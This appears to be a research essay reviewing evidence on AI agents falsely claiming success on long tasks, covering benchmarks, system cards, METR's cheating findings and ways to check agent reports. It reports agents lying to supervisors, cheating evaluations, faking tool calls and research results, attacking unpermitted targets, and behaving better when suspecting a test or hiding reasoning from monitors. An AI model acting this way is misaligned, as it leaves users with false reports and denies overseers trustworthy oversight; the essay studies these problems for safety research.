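Every run had the same 14 tasks, so these rates can't show whether a longer job produces more deception. Xu and colleagues varied the pressure instead. Deception rose from low to high pressure in both models tested this way. GPT-4o's rate then dropped at the highest level, apparently because it tended to respond to events at that level with a statement about being honest and reliable.

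They also argue that long interactions bring out deception that short tests miss, because the same models scored lower on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o deceived in 63.7% of exchanges in their test and in 29.3% of cases on DeceptionBench. For o4-mini, the rates were 31.3% in their test and 5.0% on SnitchBench. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, since the tasks, the pressure and the definition of a case also changed. SnitchBench, judging by its title, tests whether models report concerning behaviour to the authorities, not whether they lie to a supervisor.

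In their other comparison, which is better controlled, the auditing model judged the deception twice, once from only the step after each event and once with the whole history up to that point. With the history, it found 7.1% more deceptive instances, some of them omissions or misrepresentations that appeared several turns after the event. This comparison varies how much the auditor reads rather than how long the agent works, but it suggests that studies of short excerpts miss some false reports. A judge that reads more text may also raise more false alarms.

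One of their case studies shows how a long exchange can lead to a false claim. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a specific identifier whenever it cited certain documents. After getting the citations wrong several times, the agent said it had "internalized the requirements", then got them wrong again. A test with one request and one answer couldn't have produced that claim, because the agent would have had no earlier warning to respond to. We can't tell from this case how common the problem is.

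### Cheating on METR's long tasks

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains some of the strongest evidence of misconduct on long tasks, but that evidence is about cheating rather than misreporting. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, to get a better score. An agent can cheat and admit it, so a cheating rate doesn't measure how often agents misreport.

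METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Besides the two time horizons given earlier, METR calculated a third by discarding the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
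| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle row is so uncertain because METR detected cheating in every run it had on several of the most informative long tasks, and had no runs left on those tasks after discarding the cheating ones. This doesn't establish that length leads to cheating. The tasks may have had flaws that were easy to exploit, and METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

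The missing runs are a serious problem for anyone studying reports, because excluding cheating removes the long tasks that researchers most want to know about. Suppose again that an agent misreports 20% of its failures and that its risk of failure is constant. With a horizon of 71 hours, 3.3% of its completion reports on 16-hour tasks would be false. Across the confidence interval in the middle row, that share ranges from 21% to almost zero.

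In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells users to supervise the model's coding work, "particularly over long trajectories", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The article also reports that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. That rate covers tasks of every length, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI singled out long ones.

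METR had already found similar behaviour in agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered these agents. On hard tasks, they "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or to look as though they had. METR's examples of deception include lying to users and erasing evidence. In some of the runs on long tasks that appeared to succeed, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way.

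The incidents came from system cards, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. They show that agents do these things under realistic conditions, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without the total number of runs. They also can't be used to separate the effect of task length from that of difficulty, since METR's hard tasks tend to be long.

### What changed along with length

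| Study | How length entered | What else differed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2 to 10 stages per feature | the features, and mistakes inherited from earlier stages | self-tests and unnoticed errors |
| Rahman and colleagues | the steps each run happened to take, up to 200 | the kind of work and the feedback | mistakes, with some cases of faked success |
| *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* | the searches each agent chose to make | whether the agent had found the evidence | correct answers |
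| Xu and colleagues | fixed at 14 tasks | pressure | deceptive messages |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | the human time for each task | difficulty, and possibly how easy the task was to exploit | cheating |

Only Xu and colleagues measured false or misleading messages directly, and theirs is the one study in which length stayed fixed.

Measuring the other differences between short and long tasks and correcting for them statistically may not be enough. In *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, GPT-5.4 graded METR's tasks on a range of factors that might make them hard for AI systems. The author took the results as a moderate update towards the view that simple, measurable properties of a task don't describe very well what makes tasks difficult for these systems. A researcher who adjusted for human time and ease of checking could therefore still be comparing easy short tasks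 with hard long ones.

### Greenblatt's argument about large tasks

Ryan Greenblatt argues in his post for Redwood Research that agents oversell their work mostly on large or difficult tasks that aren't ordinary software engineering and that a program can't easily check. He bases this on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For example, he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of models to learn "A is B" without inferring "B is A". The agent often skipped substantial parts of the project or did less than he had asked, and didn't mention this in its report.

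When Greenblatt asks an agent whether it followed all of its instructions, the agent typically admits right away that it didn't. So the agent was able to give an accurate account, and Greenblatt suspects that training made its first report misleading. If graders of hard-to-check tasks can't see what is missing, an agent may score better by leaving out the parts it would visibly get wrong and not mentioning the omission.

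He also makes two observations that link the problem to length. One is that agents tend to stop early and claim to have finished when their context window is filling up. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and often stopped just before running out. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, and he estimates that it starts doing this at roughly 500,000 to 700,000. The problem started much later in Opus 4.6, which suggests that the number of tokens alone isn't responsible. It was also milder, but Opus 4.6 is a better model in other ways, which may explain some of the difference.

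When a project passes from one agent to the next, the new agent relies on the previous agent's write-up. Greenblatt also finds that a misleading write-up can fool both the new agent and an AI reviewer. The new agent may then repeat a false claim it has no particular reason to doubt, so the final report can be wrong even though the last agent hid nothing. Longer projects have more of these handovers.

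Even in Greenblatt's account, a task's size alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause problems. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he writes that agents do better the more a task is straightforward engineering, even if it is extremely large. They make big errors along the way, but they can see what isn't working and fix it. METR found that agents can finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress is easy to verify. Both statements are about success, and neither shows that agents report accurately on such projects. But they suggest that an agent has much less trouble on a long job if it keeps getting feedback when it is wrong.

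Greenblatt's post appeared on both LessWrong and Redwood Research's own site, and the replies mostly don't dispute what he saw. On LessWrong, an AI lab employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" praised the post strongly, objecting to a "missing mood" rather than to any particular claim. On Redwood's site, a commenter reported related behaviour in a project called AI Village, where agents had cheated in a hacking challenge. These replies offer some support from people with different experience, including one whom Greenblatt was arguing against. However, such replies are to be expected from readers who cared enough to comment, and they add no counts.

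Greenblatt finds misbehaviour more common when he pushes agents near the limits of their ability, and he guesses this will remain true. This fits the pattern in which misreporting depends on a task's length relative to the model's time horizon. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the problems he describes would be greatly reduced on tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

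### Why easier tasks can look worse

Advani found that agents in AppWorld misreported a larger share of their failures on easier tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Greenblatt, who is describing how often he gets back work that an agent has oversold. That also depends on how often the agent fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AppWorld agents failed 60% of the easiest tasks and 90% of the hardest, and recorded "success" whenever they succeeded.

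| | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
| Misreporting rate given failure (Advani) | 88.2% | 70.1% |
| False claims per run | 52.9% | 63.1% |
| False share of completion reports | 57.0% | 86.3% |

With these failure rates, agents misreport a smaller share of their failures on hard tasks, but users still receive more false claims on them. The number of false claims per run rises with difficulty only if agents fail more than about 1.26 times as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, which is impossible if they already fail 80% of the easiest. The share of completion reports that are false can rise with a smaller increase in the failure rate. If agents fail 60% of the easiest tasks, failing just over 65% of the hardest is enough.

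The choice of denominator can reconcile what Greenblatt and Advani observed, but Greenblatt's explanation still conflicts with Advani's data. If training has taught agents to hide gaps in large jobs that are hard to check, the misreporting rate among failures should be higher on those jobs, but in AppWorld it was lower on the harder tasks.

The two sets of tasks may be too different to compare, because Greenblatt's agents ran on much newer models, worked for far longer and could describe partial results in their own words.

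"Hard" may also mean different things in the two settings. Failures may be more obvious on AppWorld's harder tasks than on its easier ones, but no error appears when an agent leaves out part of a research project. If agents mainly misreport failures that occur without an obvious sign, their misreporting rate could fall with difficulty in AppWorld and rise with size in Greenblatt's projects. This explanation would fit the errors that went unnoticed in *FEATUREARC* and the faked results in tasks with no automatic check.

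OverclaimBench fits this explanation less well, because its agents claimed a complete review about equally often, no matter how little they had read. An agent that has opened only one of 240 proofs can tell that it hasn't finished, even without an error message.

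## Have gains on short tasks carried over to long runs?

Newer models make far fewer false success claims than older ones on several tests that developers designed to provoke such claims. It is much less clear whether they have improved on long runs, because most of the published gains are reported without task lengths. OverclaimBench includes large jobs, but it has no results for models from before OpenAI started training against the problem.

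### OpenAI's remedy after o3

In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce investigated a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched that month. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that models claim to have taken actions they never took. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document, that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up past experiences.

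OpenAI's explanation involves reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Behaviour that earns high scores becomes more common. If the grader can't reliably tell real success from apparent success, the model can learn to trick the grader, even when the model's reasoning shows that it is unsure.

To remedy this, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some were coding tasks that were too big for the model or had an obstacle it couldn't remove, such as no network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool, made it return errors, or removed something the model needed, such as the image a question was about.

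When OpenAI has made a task impossible, any claim of full success is false. The grader can identify such a claim just by reading the report, and doesn't have to check the agent's work, which is difficult.

OpenAI then compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning model:

| Test | What a task involves | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding | a coding job with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
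| Deceptive responses, browsing | a question that needs a broken tool | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing image | a question about an absent chart | 87% | 9% |
| Correctly declined to answer | a question with no proper answer | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, and deception fell by 64% to 90% on them. The last row comes from AbstentionBench, a broader public benchmark of vague, ill-posed and unanswerable questions. The share of questions that the model answered when it should have declined fell from 56% to 47%, or by about a sixth. This smaller drop is a reason not to assume that a 64% drop on one test means a similar drop elsewhere. It doesn't show that honesty training stops working outside familiar settings, because a model can also fail to decline when it hasn't noticed the problem with a question.

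The improvement also appeared outside artificial tests, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over these conversations. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final GPT-5. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. OpenAI counted many kinds of deception, some minor, such as omitting citations that the instructions required.

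None of these results includes a task length. The production figures count single responses, and a question about a missing image probably needs only one reply. The usual measure of length doesn't apply to an impossible coding job, because no skilled human could finish it. The closest equivalent would be how long someone works before reaching the obstacle. An agent that finds straight away that it has no network access has little work to misdescribe and an obvious reason to stop, unlike one that has worked for three hours and skipped a fifth of the requirements.

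*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, an outside evaluation by Apollo Research, found GPT-5 less honest than o3 in at least one respect, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests. In one test, Apollo gave each model a goal and recorded whether it reported a false value. With a strongly worded goal, GPT-5 did so in 21% of runs and o3 in 1%. Lying to serve a goal isn't the same as overstating finished work, but training can evidently reduce one kind of dishonesty without reducing every other kind.

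### What developers have reported since

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, kept a section on deception. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI added two behaviours that had appeared in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Because the list of behaviours has changed, readers can't treat the deception results in successive cards as a continuous series.

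OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI removes the assistant's last turn from a past conversation, the new model writes a replacement, and an automated judge labels it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that simulated ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5's.

That 30% is a rough figure. OpenAI compared many categories using a lenient significance threshold and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. When it checked the simulation against real GPT-5.5 traffic, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than a 30% drop (a factor of about 1.4). Much of that error should cancel out because both models went through the same simulation, but probably not all of it.

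OpenAI simulated internal agentic coding work in the same way and found that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one example, Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

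These two results measure different behaviours. The coding comparison covers many kinds of severe misconduct, such as deleting the wrong virtual machines, whereas OpenAI classes overclaiming success as usually low in severity. Sol could have become more reckless with other people's data and still written more accurate reports. OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and saw stronger effects when the system prompt stressed persistence. Many people presumably choose those settings for long jobs.

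Astra did better than Sol on all the relevant tests. OpenAI's system card (2026) describes a coding test that counts misleading statements in the final message, including false claims to have done or verified something. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was about four times Astra's. In a simpler test, the task called for a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra.

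| Models | What counts as a case | Task length | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | misrepresenting completed work in simulated chats | one reply | about 30% lower for Sol | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | a misleading final message on a coding task | not given | about 4 times lower for Astra | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | not admitting that search was unavailable | not given | about 10 times lower for Astra | OpenAI |
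| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | any low-severity misbehaviour in simulated internal coding | one turn of agent work | 19.46% for Sol, 13.62% for Astra | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | falsified labels in a simulated research task | not given | 36% for Sol, 0.17% for Astra | Apollo Research, for OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | a misleading report on an incomplete file review | 17,000 to 381,000 tokens to read | 93.6% for the three together | Smyth and colleagues |

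Anthropic also measures false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, its system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 score "false completion claims". *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims about the model's own actions and in important omissions. That description can't be compared with OpenAI's figures or tied to a task length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. On OverclaimBench, though, most of the incomplete reviews by Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 still ended in a misleading report.

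The companies that trained the models reported nearly all of the gains. Outside evaluators also depend on the developers to some extent. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about the test. METR also lists its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership with the developer, although it accepts no payment for this work.

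### How much of Astra's improvement is real?

The best evidence on ordinary work is the simulation of internal coding. OpenAI had Sol and Astra each write the final turn of the same 54,218 tasks, while another model simulated the tools. Severe flags fell from 73 to 34. Low-severity flags, which would include most false success claims, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, a 30% drop. Flags associated with deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that decreased.

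I am cautious about this 30%, mainly because OpenAI detected the misbehaviour with a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from Astra revealing less rather than misbehaving less.

A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning can miss a false report. In tests with broken tools and impossible coding tasks, OpenAI had already found cases where Sol's reasoning identified the problem, and sometimes included a plan to disclose it, but the final message still presented unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. The coding test with the fourfold difference is less likely to miss false reports because it counts misleading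 statements in the final message.

A model may also behave better because it thinks someone is testing it. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. That gap of 6.8 percentage points is larger than the 5.8-point drop in low-severity flags, so in principle it could explain the whole drop. For that to be true, suspicion must have prevented a flag in nearly every additional suspicious run, which seems unlikely. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. The concern is more serious for Apollo's tests, where Astra voiced suspicion in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

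The simulation is also weak evidence about long runs. OpenAI replaced only the last turn of each conversation, so Astra was reporting on work that other models had mostly done. In a full long run, Astra would have to detect and disclose its own earlier mistakes.

### Does the OverclaimBench result mean the remedy failed?

The GPT-5.6 models came out about eleven months after OpenAI described its training remedy, and 205 of their 219 incomplete OverclaimBench reviews (93.6%) had misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues didn't run o3 or any other model without the training, so we can't tell whether it lowered the rate.

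The remedy also targeted a different situation, because OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do a task, whereas every review in OverclaimBench can be completed. A model could learn to report a missing file or a broken tool without learning to report that it stopped reading halfway through. Later training may also have weakened the remedy's effect.

The remedy might also have reduced explicit false claims without making the reports more candid overall. The three GPT-5.6 models made such a claim in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews, compared with 65.1% for the three Claude models. But they didn't mention the gap in another 45.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude. We might expect this if training had taught the GPT models to avoid stating falsehoods but not to volunteer bad news. This is only a guess, because Grok-4.6 left out the gap even more often, and the models differ in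 many other ways.

Still, the result limits how much the remedy can have achieved on these tasks. Of the incomplete reviews, 93.6% were misleading, so the remedy can have lowered that share by at most 6.4 percentage points from a maximum of 100%, or by about 10 points allowing for sampling error. On OpenAI's coding test, deception fell by 30 points. Unless the remedy also changed which reviews the models left incomplete, it can't have produced a similar gain in overall candour on OverclaimBench. Explicit claims, though, could have fallen by half or more.

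### Why gains might not reach long runs

On an easy task, a model that aims to finish the work behaves the same way as one that aims to appear finished, because doing the work is the simplest way to look successful. A longer or more tedious task takes more effort to do, but claiming to have done it takes no more effort than before. Smyth and colleagues offer two accounts of how training could produce a model that then claims success without doing the work.

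One account, close to Greenblatt's, is that training may penalise disclosure because the grader can't tell false claims of success from true ones. Smyth and colleagues cite research showing that human evaluators rate assertive answers as more factual than they are, and that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more accurate.

A small calculation shows why this would affect long tasks most. Suppose that a false claim of success earns a score of 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it, and that the grader catches a share *d* of them. An honest admission earns a score of *a*. Honesty then earns more on average only if

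*a* > 1 − *d*.

Suppose a success claim earns a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it as false. If the grader catches 90% of false claims on short tasks, admitting failure must earn slightly more than 0.1 to be better rewarded than a false claim. If it catches 20% on long tasks, admitting failure must earn more than 0.8. Finishing a long task then earns less than 0.2 more than giving up, which is a poor incentive to do hours of work.

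The developer could instead penalize the false claims that the grader catches. If *d* is 20% and an admission earns 0.2, the penalty would have to be more than three times the reward for success. A penalty that large would also heavily punish true reports that the grader wrongly rejected.

Smyth and colleagues' other explanation could hold even with a reliable grader. If training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, nothing in training distinguishes the goal of finishing from the goal of saying it has finished. The difference appears only when a task takes more effort than the ones the model trained on. If this explanation is correct, training on harder tasks with a reliable grader should help, whereas if poor graders are the problem, training on harder tasks with the same graders would make reports less accurate.

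How graders assign scores could add to either problem. They often give a whole run a single score, so a high score for the result also reinforces whatever the agent did along the way, including steps it skipped or invented. A grader that reads the full transcript can still return a single score because, as Smyth and colleagues point out, showing it the transcript and scoring the individual steps are separate choices.

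Training on short tasks may also leave more work unfinished. Smyth and colleagues cite studies finding that models trained on short interactions can stop early even when they have time to continue, and that agents may not use all their available tool calls. More unfinished jobs could lead to more false success claims, even if the agent were no more likely to misreport each one.

There is some direct evidence that training can affect models in these ways. According to Smyth and colleagues, *Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they think graders reward, including when this favours task completion over honesty. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that when models learned to cheat during the kind of coding training that developers use in production, the cheating led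 to broader misbehaviour. Standard safety training then removed this misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is a clear precedent for a gain that appears in one setting but not in another. It fits the GPT-5.6 card, where reports in simulated chats improved while severe misconduct in coding increased. But MacDiarmid's team compared chat with agentic work, which can take only two minutes, so their result doesn't show whether gains on short agentic tasks carry over to long ones. They also measured misbehaviour much broader than false reports.

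### Why they might

The strongest reason for optimism is that the remedy doesn't need a grader that can check long work. A developer could place the obstacle several hours into a job, and the grader could still mark any claim of full success as false. This would extend OpenAI's method to long runs, though it would take more computing time. But the model might learn to spot impossible tasks rather than to be honest. In OpenAI's tests with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored far more than it did in simulated deployment.

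Developers can also reward honesty separately from performance. Briefly's *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its answer, listing the instructions, assessing whether the answer followed them and noting any uncertainties. OpenAI scores the confession for honesty alone, so admitting to a hacked test raises the score. Greenblatt's experience suggests that this could work on large projects, since his agents usually admitted skipping instructions when he asked them. The grader must still recognise false confessions, which brings back some of the difficulty of checking agents' claims on long tasks.

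Honesty training doesn't have to target each kind of false claim separately. In tests with models that generate statements they believe to be false, Anthropic found that two of the best ways to make them more honest were fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompting for honesty. If honesty carries over between subjects, it may also carry over from short tasks to long ones.

Graders who can read the transcript could catch many of the false claims that a convincing summary hides, provided the transcript is genuine. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tested ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Those agents were trying to game a very hard cybersecurity test, so this doesn't mean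 that agents commonly forge records, but a developer who trains against transcripts has to consider the possibility.

Models admit failure in some settings where the task was possible. Claude Opus 5 did so in some of its OverclaimBench reviews, and GPT-5.2, which came after OpenAI's remedy, claimed success in only 13% of its tau2-bench failures. There is no tau2-bench baseline from an earlier OpenAI model, but the result suggests that these models can be honest about ordinary failures as well as impossible tasks.

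Some evidence also suggests that better behaviour can carry over to very hard tasks, though this evidence is about cheating rather than reporting. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted an easier target they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating in Astra's training but hadn't built training tasks to match this test.

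A test by the UK's AI Security Institute was less reassuring. It placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. So Astra's restraint carried over to one unfamiliar hard task but not fully to another, and clear instructions made a large difference. If reporting works similarly, asking an agent to list what it didn't do might help. But OverclaimBench agents often hid gaps even though the prompt asked how they had scoped the review.

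Even perfect honesty training would not stop an agent from making false claims that it believes, such as those based on the kind of unnoticed error that was so common in *FEATUREARC*.

### Which pattern fits the record?

As described earlier, the misreporting rate given failure could fall in newer models at every task length, fall only on short tasks, or depend on a task's length relative to the model's time horizon. To distinguish these patterns, we would need rates for an older and a newer model on both short and long tasks. The published figures don't include such a set, but they rule out some explanations.

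A longer horizon can't explain much of the improvement from o3 to GPT-5, and OpenAI's training is a much better explanation. By METR's estimates, GPT-5's horizon was only about a quarter longer than o3's. In the earlier example, quadrupling the horizon halved the misreporting rate, so by the same relationship an increase of a quarter would lower it by about 10%. Deception on OpenAI's coding test fell by 64%. The longer horizon could account for that alone only if misreporting rose about 25-fold every time task length doubled, which is not plausible over any useful range.

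The remaining possibilities are that false success claims fell at every task length or only on short tasks. For the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, I think a limited gain fits better. Deception fell a lot on tests that resembled the training, and misrepresented work became less common in simulated chats. But on OverclaimBench, candour could have improved only very slightly overall. Task length may not be what limited the gain, because the OverclaimBench reviews were also feasible and tedious, whereas the training tasks were impossible. Even the smallest review, which a person could read in under an hour, may differ from OpenAI's tests in ways that matter more than its size.

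Astra's results are harder to interpret. It improved on the coding test, the broken search tool and the simulated internal work, as we would expect if misreporting had fallen at every task length. But better reports on short tasks alone could produce the same results, because the totals for the simulated work combine tasks of every length and short ones may dominate. Astra may also fail less often. A longer horizon could explain some of the improvement too, but we can't repeat the calculation we made for o3 and GPT-5, because METR's estimates for Sol depend heavily on how METR treats cheating.

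## How can a report be checked when the run lasts for hours?

A user can check the report on a two-minute job by scrolling up. After a run of an hour or more, reading everything the agent did can take longer than the run, and a researcher measuring how often reports are false has to check hundreds of runs. It is quicker to test only the result, look up individual claims or give the transcript to a model. All of these shortcuts miss some false reports. For studies of task length, it also matters whether they miss more on long runs.

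### What a transcript costs to read

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks in a command-line terminal, such as repairing a broken data pipeline. Most tasks had a 90-minute limit. The average run took 88.9 minutes and 239 steps, used 9.79 million tokens and cost $10.79. By comparison, *Mid-Harness* (2026) reports medians of 28 steps and 10.5 minutes for the shorter tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

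The transcripts are much shorter than 9.79 million tokens. A model has no memory between steps, so the harness sends it the conversation so far at each step. Li and colleagues count both input and output tokens and charge all the input at full price, so their total almost certainly counts early messages again at every later step.

Dividing 9.79 million tokens by 239 steps gives about 41,000 tokens per step. If a transcript grows steadily from almost nothing, its average length during the run is half its final length, so the final transcript has about 82,000 tokens. The full record would be about twice that long if the harness replaced the history with a short summary halfway through.

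The table below estimates how much it would cost for a model to read the transcript once, and how long it would take a person. The cost is based on a price of $5 per million tokens, roughly what Li and colleagues' figures imply for GPT-5.5. The time is based on three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, as before.

| Reader | 82,000 tokens | 9.79 million tokens, if none were repeats |
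|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.41 | $49 |
| Person | 4.1 hours | 490 hours |

Reading the transcript would take a person almost three times as long as the agent took to do the work. Reviewers skip a lot of terminal output, but they also read code more slowly than prose. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, the human reading costs about $246, or 600 times as much as the model's. An eight-hour run at the same pace would produce about 440,000 tokens, which a model could read for $2.20 and a person in 22 hours.

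*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses the objection that reading logs costs too much. Researchers may need a top model to read million-token transcripts several times while they refine their instructions, and could spend the money on more runs instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judge reads the transcript only a few times, whereas the agent rereads it at every step. The estimate above supports them, since one reading takes less than 1% of the tokens the run used. But if the judge rereads the whole transcript for each claim, checking 40 claims would cost about $16, more than the average run.

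### Checking the result

Checking the end state doesn't have to take more work as the transcript gets longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions that changed only two things in the outside world. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A checker could find the mistake by looking at those two changes and skipping most of the run.

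The main expense is writing the check. Li and colleagues needed a reference solution and a hidden test program for every task, and kept only 46 of 120 candidate tasks. Their program scores each part of a task separately and then takes a weighted average:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ,

where *r*ₖ is the score for part *k*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ₖ is its weight. The separate scores are more useful than the average for checking a report. If an agent says that the file reader works but the charts don't, a checker can test the two statements separately, which a single pass or fail doesn't allow.

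Li and colleagues also found 14 "false finishes", in which an agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75 but hadn't passed. On one task, seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87, with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues don't analyse what the agents said when they stopped, so these can't be counted as false success claims. In 79% of the unresolved runs, the agent was still working when time ran out, so it may never have written a final report.

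The check can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Advani used a later version of tau-bench, so the 50% error rate may not apply, but some of the false successes in Advani's airline data could be grading errors.

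A check can also pass when the requested feature doesn't work. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. The repair was supposed to make an explicit `flush` command immediately send any text that the program had written but not yet sent. The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point.

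Qwen3-Coder-30B's repair made every write trigger a flush but left the explicit `flush` command broken. It passed the official test because the writes had already triggered the event the test checked for. When Gao cleared the record after the write and then called `flush`, nothing happened. The repair also crashed on outputs that had no flush function, which the original code had handled. If the agent had reported that the command now worked, the official test would have supported a false claim.

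In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke the program that runs the tests, so no tests ran in either suite. The agent still claimed that it had fixed the problem. A checker that only looked for failed tests would have found none. Both models in Gao's repair experiments are fairly small, and these cases don't show how often such mistakes happen.

### Matching claims to the log

Searching a transcript for the action that a claim implies takes less computation than any other way of checking it, and almost none even when the transcript is very long. If the agent says it ran the tests, a program can look for the test command. Dhuri's check for test runs and the file counts in OverclaimBench both work this way. Like every method that relies on the transcript, the search requires logs stored where the agent can't alter them.

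*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies the idea to a wider range of claims. Each claim comes with a pointer to its source and a label for the type of evidence. In the paper's example, a program checks the claim that a user's savings goal for a house is $20,000 by comparing it with the stored value. Checking the claim that a report blames February's overspending on one-off Amazon purchases takes some interpretation, so a model does it, reading only the claim and the cited passage. The system rejects a third claim, that the agent emailed the report, because it can't retrieve the cited source.

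Checking a claim against only the passage it cites reduces the reading, but the checker can't detect contrary evidence elsewhere. Suppose an agent passes its tests in the first hour and breaks the code in the third. The early test result is real and would appear to support a final claim that the tests pass. In a long run, the agent has more time to make changes that outdate earlier evidence, so the checker also needs to look for later changes.

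Matching also can't show what a real result proves, as with the agent that vouched for its new fix after a health check of the previous version. Gao tested whether two models could interpret the results of checks correctly, using 16 checks under several conditions, for 128 assigned outputs. The models delivered 122 verdicts, all of them correct. However, 16 outputs misreported facts about the check, and another 11 claimed more than the check had established. Comparing only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

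### Splitting a report into claims

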